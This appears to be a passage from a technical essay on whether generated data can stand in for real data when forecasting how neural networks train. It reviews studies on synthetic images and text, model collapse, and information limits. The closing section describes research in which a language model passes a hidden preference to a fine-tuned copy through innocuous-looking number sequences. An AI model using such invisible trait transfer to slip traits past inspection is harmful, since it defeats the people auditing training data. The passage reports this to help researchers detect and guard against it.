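The lack of variety becomes obvious in a larger sample. A sample of 28,000 draws from the 550 million stored examples has about an even chance of containing a repeat, whereas a sufficiently varied source would almost never produce one. Yet no single draw has more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of repeating an earlier one. As in the hybrid argument, many tiny advantages add up to a large one.

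But a simulator can fail such a test badly and still be very useful. The learner in the earlier example, which drew its training data from a stored corpus ten times as large as its training set, did almost as well as with fresh data. Yet a training set of a million draws would contain nearly 50,000 repeats, so a short program that looks for duplicates would detect the simulation every time. A forecaster needs the learner's results to stay the same, which is a much weaker requirement than making the simulated data indistinguishable from real data.

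### Questions that depend only on averages

Suppose a circuit of size s can usually answer a yes-or-no question about a labelling from m random labelled examples, at least in clear-cut cases. The question might be whether a small network trained on those examples would reach a certain accuracy. Dwork and Tankala also use supersimulators to prove that, give or take a small margin, the answer depends only on the average label within each of a limited number of groups of inputs. For a fixed m, a circuit of size proportional to s can sort the inputs into these groups.

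This is close to a theorem in favour of targeted fidelity. A simulator that reproduced the group averages could get every other detail of the labels wrong and still give nearly the right answer. But the proof's upper limit on the number of groups is too large to be useful for real training sets. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, the limit for m examples is 2^(2ᵐ), which is already about 10³⁰⁸ for ten examples. The proof also derives the groups from the circuit that answers the question, so a researcher using this method to find them would have to start from the training run itself.

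Complexity theory therefore gives the objection only limited support. The lower bounds hold for targets chosen to be hard, and nobody has shown that human text is one of them. The bound of 1/ε² also doesn't apply to a short program, a stored corpus or an already trained language model. The best support the theory offers is the link between fooling observers and predicting labels. When the inputs are real, a simulator that fools every circuit as large as the trained learner must predict the labels about as well as the learner does, even if the simulator is much smaller.

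## How a generator's errors change what a network learns

Worst-case bounds leave open how much a generator's errors matter in practice. To measure this, a researcher can train one network on generated examples and another on real ones, then test both on real data. Most people who have run such experiments wanted a better model or generator, but a forecaster needs the two networks to turn out the same. By that standard, generators have reproduced the course of training fairly well, and a little evidence suggests that they preserve rankings of methods. They often get absolute accuracy wrong and do worst on rare cases.

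### Training dynamics

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, came closest to studying training through a model of the data. They asked why networks that can memorise their training images still do well on new ones. They had to compare a network that sees the same 50,000 images 100 times with an identical network that gets a new image every time. The second network needs 5 million images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training.

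So they generated the rest with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. The model was trained on the CIFAR-10 training images and produced 6 million new ones without labels. A large pretrained classifier, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% accurate, then labeled them.

The main measure was soft error, which is 1 minus the probability that a network assigns to the correct label. The network trained repeatedly on the same images and the one trained on fresh images had nearly the same soft error on unseen images until the first had almost memorised its training set. This held for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, the difference was often within 3 percentage points. The designs that did well on limited data were therefore the ones that learned quickly from unlimited data.

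To see whether this depended on generated images, the team repeated the comparison with 155,000 real photographs of dogs and birds. One network saw 10,000 of them 120 times. The other saw the full set fewer than eight times, with random crops and flips to vary them. The two networks again ended close together. This is a reasonable check, although the task is easy (a ResNet18 gets about 95% right after training on 10,000 images) and a photograph seen eight times isn't really new. The original comparison used generated images on both sides, so many of the generator's errors probably cancelled.

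The preparation was circular because the generator had learned from all 50,000 real training images, and the classifier that supplied the labels had learned from those and others. The team also had to do every training run in full. But they could then run an experiment that would have been impossible with CIFAR-10 alone, however much compute they used.

The network that rereads its images is in effect learning from a table of real samples, like the generator in *A Tale of Tails*, so the experiment gives some idea of how long such a table can substitute for fresh data. The 50,000 stored images could replace 5 million new ones by soft error but not by test loss. A network that rereads the same images for long enough becomes more and more certain of its answers, which moves its test loss far from that of the network with fresh images, while its soft error stays close. The substitution also fails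 in some simple settings, such as a linear regression with 20 examples, where Nakkiran and colleagues found that fresh data gave much better results.

### Rankings of methods

The same team trained two networks on 50,000 images of each kind and measured their error rates, averaged over five runs:

| Network | Trained and tested on real images | Trained on generated, tested on real | Trained and tested on generated |
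|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.0% | 11.0% | 10.6% |
| WideResNet28-10 | 3.2% | 8.8% | 9.7% |

Training on generated images raised the error on real images by 6.0 points for the ResNet18 and 5.6 points for the WideResNet. Both increases are more than three times the real gap between the networks, which is 1.8 points, but they are so similar that the WideResNet still has the lower error. Targeted fidelity relies on errors cancelling in this way. A researcher who had only generated images for training and testing would also have picked the right network, but would have measured a lead of 0.9 points, half the real one.

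This is a single comparison, and the two networks differ in training as well as architecture because the WideResNet was trained with cutout, which hides a random patch of each training image. The 500 random designs would have tested rankings much better, but the team trained them only on generated images.

### Absolute accuracy on images

In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) replaced every training image in the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the generated images, and tested it on real photographs. The network classified 42.7% of the photographs correctly when trained on images from BigGAN-deep, the best GAN of the time, compared with 73.1% when trained on real images. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) had already used this kind of test and found that the quality of GAN images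 fell as the datasets became more complex.

VQ-VAE-2, a generator of another type, raised the accuracy to 54.8%. Its Fréchet inception distance, the standard measure of realism, was 38, compared with 12 for BigGAN-deep (lower is better). The measure therefore ranked the two generators in the wrong order as sources of training data, so choosing a generator for a simulation by how realistic its output looks would be risky.

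Generators then improved quickly. In *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023), a classifier trained only on images from Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, reached 69.2% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs. That is within 4 points of the accuracy Ravuri and Vinyals measured with real training images, though the two training procedures may differ in detail. On some classes, the classifier did better than one trained on real images. But Imagen had first been adapted to ImageNet, so these results still required the real dataset.

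In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained vision transformers on 125,000 to 4 million images from off-the-shelf text-to-image models and measured the loss on real ImageNet photographs. The loss fell as a power law as the number of images grew, but with a smaller exponent than for real images. The exponent also depended heavily on the generator's settings, including the wording of the prompts and how strictly the images had to follow them. With default settings the curve was nearly flat. A scaling exponent measured on generated images therefore partly reflects how the generator was run.

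The curve flattened beyond about 4 million images. A larger network continued the power law to about 8 million, so the flattening was partly due to the smaller network's capacity and not only to the generator. Fan and colleagues say the results were poor mainly because the generators could not draw certain classes at all. In some other classes, accuracy improved faster with generated images than with real ones, so an average over all classes hides errors in both directions.

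The team also trained CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. With 371 million captions, models trained on generated pictures averaged 48.8% on 15 classification tasks, against 65.7% for models trained on real ones. Models trained on real pictures had already reached 49.8% with 16 million captions, less than a twentieth as many. The gap varied widely by task. On STL-10, which covers ten common kinds of animals and vehicles, models scored 95.7% with generated pictures and 97.0% with real ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they scored 26.2% and 75.6%.

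### The stored images did better

If a generator learned from a stored collection, a researcher can often use examples from that collection instead of generating new ones. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tested this alternative with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on about 2 billion captioned pictures. They fine-tuned a CLIP model either on pictures Stable Diffusion generated for a task or on relevant real pictures retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data.

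One task was to tell aircraft models apart. With a new last layer fitted on the task's own training images, CLIP's accuracy was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated pictures, and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved ones. By this measure, 500,000 generated pictures matched 15,000 retrieved ones, but without the new last layer, CLIP scored 28.9% after training on the generated pictures and 39.5% after training on the retrieved ones. Generated pictures did not beat retrieved ones on any of the five tasks.

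To find the cause, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which left the content mostly intact but added the generator's typical blurs and distortions. Any amount of this alteration lowered accuracy on the aircraft task. Models trained on the altered pictures still did much better than models trained on fully generated ones, so the content of the generated pictures must also have been wrong. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated ones had the wrong engines or wheels, which are details that distinguish one aircraft from another.

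This is an instance of the data processing inequality, and it confirms that a stored corpus is the better choice wherever one exists. Geng and colleagues note that a generator is still useful when its training data are private or otherwise unavailable.

### Absolute loss on text

The largest study of generated text, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The generator, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, rewrote web pages as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers, or wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from those pages. The researchers measured each learner's loss on real text from WikiText and 14 parts of the Pile.

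Learners trained only on rewritten pages ended with about the same loss as learners trained on the original pages, but those trained only on the textbooks did notably worse. This difference makes sense because a textbook chapter written from a few keywords, unlike a paraphrase, has to come almost entirely from the generator. A forecaster could apparently have used rewritten pages to predict the loss from training on the originals, at least for models of about a billion parameters. The fitted curves imply that larger models would fall behind on rewritten text.

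The agreement may also be partly luck. The rewritten pages were cleaner than the originals but used a slightly narrower range of words, and these differences could have pushed the loss in opposite directions. Word frequencies alone don't explain the results, since the original web pages matched the test texts' word frequencies most closely and still weren't the best training data.

Mixtures of rewritten and original text gave the best results. At large data budgets, networks trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds original pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than networks trained on the original pages alone. Using the mixture to predict training on the original pages would therefore overestimate the speed of learning by the same factor.

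The ranking of the mixtures also changed with scale. For a learner with a billion parameters, a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. At a fixed 50 billion tokens, the mixture's advantage seemed to shrink as the learner grew. A small simulation could therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong mixture for a large run.

Yet all of these learning curves were smooth. Power laws fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. So a researcher can accurately forecast how a network will do with more text from the same generator and still be wrong about how it will do with real text.

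### One number for the generator's errors

A forecaster could correct for a generator's errors if a single number could describe how they affect a learner. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's loss is such a number for distillation. The teacher's size and the amount of data it learned from affected the student only through that loss, so a small teacher with long training and a large one with short training produced equally good students if their losses were equal.

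But the students in that study were trained on real web pages, so the teachers' errors affected only the probabilities the students learned to match. When a generator produces the text, its errors also change the passages the learner predicts from.

The results of Kang and colleagues suggest that one number is not enough in that case. The same Mistral model produced both the rewritten pages and the textbooks, but they had very different effects. The team also had Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrite web pages for a learner with a billion parameters. The 8-billion model's text was better than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model gave no further improvement, and its encyclopedic prose was consistently worse. This resembles the earlier finding that a teacher can be too strong for its student, although here the learner saw only text, not probabilities. Kang and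 colleagues suspect that differences in variety, style and how closely the models followed instructions explain this.

### Why more samples stop helping

Because of the data processing inequality, the error from using generated examples stops falling at some point, however many there are. Suppose a researcher flips a real coin 100 times, estimates the chance of heads, and builds a generator that uses this estimate. For a fair coin the estimate is typically off by 5 percentage points. Someone who then counts heads in m generated flips adds a sampling error of their own, and the typical total is

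√(0.25/100 + 0.25/m)

The error is 7.1 points for 100 generated flips, 5.2 for 1,000 and 5.0 for a million. Generating more flips shrinks only the second term. Pooling the real and generated flips is no better. If the researcher adds 900 generated flips to the 100 real ones and treats them all as real, the usual formula gives an error of 1.6 points, but the true error is still about 5.2.

Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove this in general with Fisher information, which measures how sharply a set of data narrows down an unknown quantity θ. Let X be the real sample and S the output of a generator built from X alone. The probability of seeing both is the probability of X given θ, multiplied by the probability that this generator produces S. The second factor does not contain θ, because the generator depends only on X. Fisher information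 comes from the way the logarithm of the probability changes with θ, so the second factor drops out:

I(X, S) = I(X)

The generated sample adds no information to the real one, and on its own it can contain no more than the real one does. The theorem does not cover a large language model used as a generator if the model has also learned from other data.

Surprisingly, then, generated data did help Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*. They simulate molecular motion, which takes a lot of computation, to estimate how strongly energy fluctuations at one moment are related to those at a later one. They trained several generators on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated motion and added generated trajectories, which made the estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of direct simulation. Because this kind of error is inversely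 proportional to the square root of the amount of data, it was 1.6 to 2.2 times smaller than without the generated trajectories. Beyond a certain number of generated trajectories, the error stopped falling or rose.

The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the best possible use of the data, and simple averages often fall short of that. Suppose a researcher has 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wants to estimate the share of the curve above 2, which is 2.3%. Counting the numbers above 2 gives a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. If the researcher knows the curve's shape and width and estimates only its mean, the typical error falls to 0.54 points, as good as counting in a sample of about 760. A generator based on this fitted curve would appear to turn 100 numbers into 760, but the extra precision comes from knowing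 the curve's shape and width. If the real source had a longer tail, the estimate would be wrong, and generating more data from the fitted curve would not correct it.

Particle physicists have measured the same effect for a GAN. Simulating collisions takes a lot of computation, so they want to know how many real events a trained generator is worth. Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, trained a GAN on 100 points from a known curve with two peaks. A large sample from the GAN described the curve better than the 100 points did, though less well than a fit with the correct formula. The GAN wasn't given the formula, but neural networks tend to produce smooth curves, and the true curve was smooth. As in the coin example, the benefit of drawing more samples from the generator levelled off.

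Dale and colleagues likewise regard generated data as a way of adding prior knowledge. Someone who trains a classifier on rotated copies of its images, for example, adds the knowledge that orientation does not matter. This is of limited use for predicting a training run. A neural network already tends to find smooth or simple patterns, so a generator built from the same real data can help it only by adding assumptions that the network lacks. The network's results then differ from those that real data would have given.

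### Rare cases

A generator's errors are usually largest for things it has rarely seen. If a table of n examples contains an item k times, and n new examples are drawn from it at random with replacement, the probability that the item is missing from the new table is about e⁻ᵏ. That is 37% for an item that occurred once and 5% for one that occurred three times. An item that disappears can't come back, so if each new table is drawn from the previous one, about 84% of the items that started with a single copy are gone after ten rounds.

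Shumailov and colleagues described this process for neural networks in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and called it model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model in rounds, each time on text generated by the previous round's model, and it became worse at predicting real text. When they kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that collapse comes from discarding the old data. In linear regression, if each round replaces the data with generated data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so after ten rounds it is ten times the error after one. If each round adds generated data to everything collected so far, the error after t rounds is only 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² times the error after one, a factor that reaches 1.55 after ten rounds and never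 exceeds 1.65. Rare items in the original sample also can't vanish, because that sample stays in the pool.

Others think even a little generated data does harm. As Kang and colleagues summarise it, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that 1% of generated text can be enough to cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Kang and colleagues' own experiments contradict this as a general rule, because mixing in rewritten web pages helped, although the results for textbooks looked more like collapse. The disagreement is partly about words, since some writers use "collapse" for a decline over many rounds and others for a learning curve that stops improving as data are added. A forecaster usually generates data only once, so the second meaning matters more here.

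Even a single round can lose rare material without much effect on the average. Kang and colleagues found that some tokens, including everyday Danish and Turkish word fragments, were common in their test texts but rare or absent in some of the training sets, and that learners had high losses on them. The original web pages also had such gaps but covered more words than the generated text.

Keeping real data is a good remedy for someone who wants a better model. It helps less with simulation, because anyone with enough real examples of a rare case can train on them directly, and the remedy is unavailable for a case with no real examples.

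### Traits that nobody can see in the data

A generator can also pass on something that inspecting its output does not reveal. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain sequence, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different families, so the numbers probably did not contain a hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode.

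A simplified version of the team's proof explains why the starting point matters. Suppose the generator and the learner began with identical parameters, and some training then moved the generator's parameters by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how much each output changes with each parameter. The generator's outputs now differ from the learner's by about JΔ. If the learner takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

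Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the learner moves towards the generator, or at least not away from it, whatever the examples are about. Training on numbers can therefore move the learner towards a generator that favours owls in its outputs.

A verifier that checks whether simulated text is typical therefore cannot be sure of catching every relevant flaw by reading it, since the same examples may affect one learner and leave another unchanged. The risk is greatest in fine-tuning experiments, where the generator is often a version of the model under study. A learner that starts from random weights has no such connection to a generator that somebody else trained. Researchers can guard against the problem by repeating part of the experiment with a generator from another family and checking whether the result changes.
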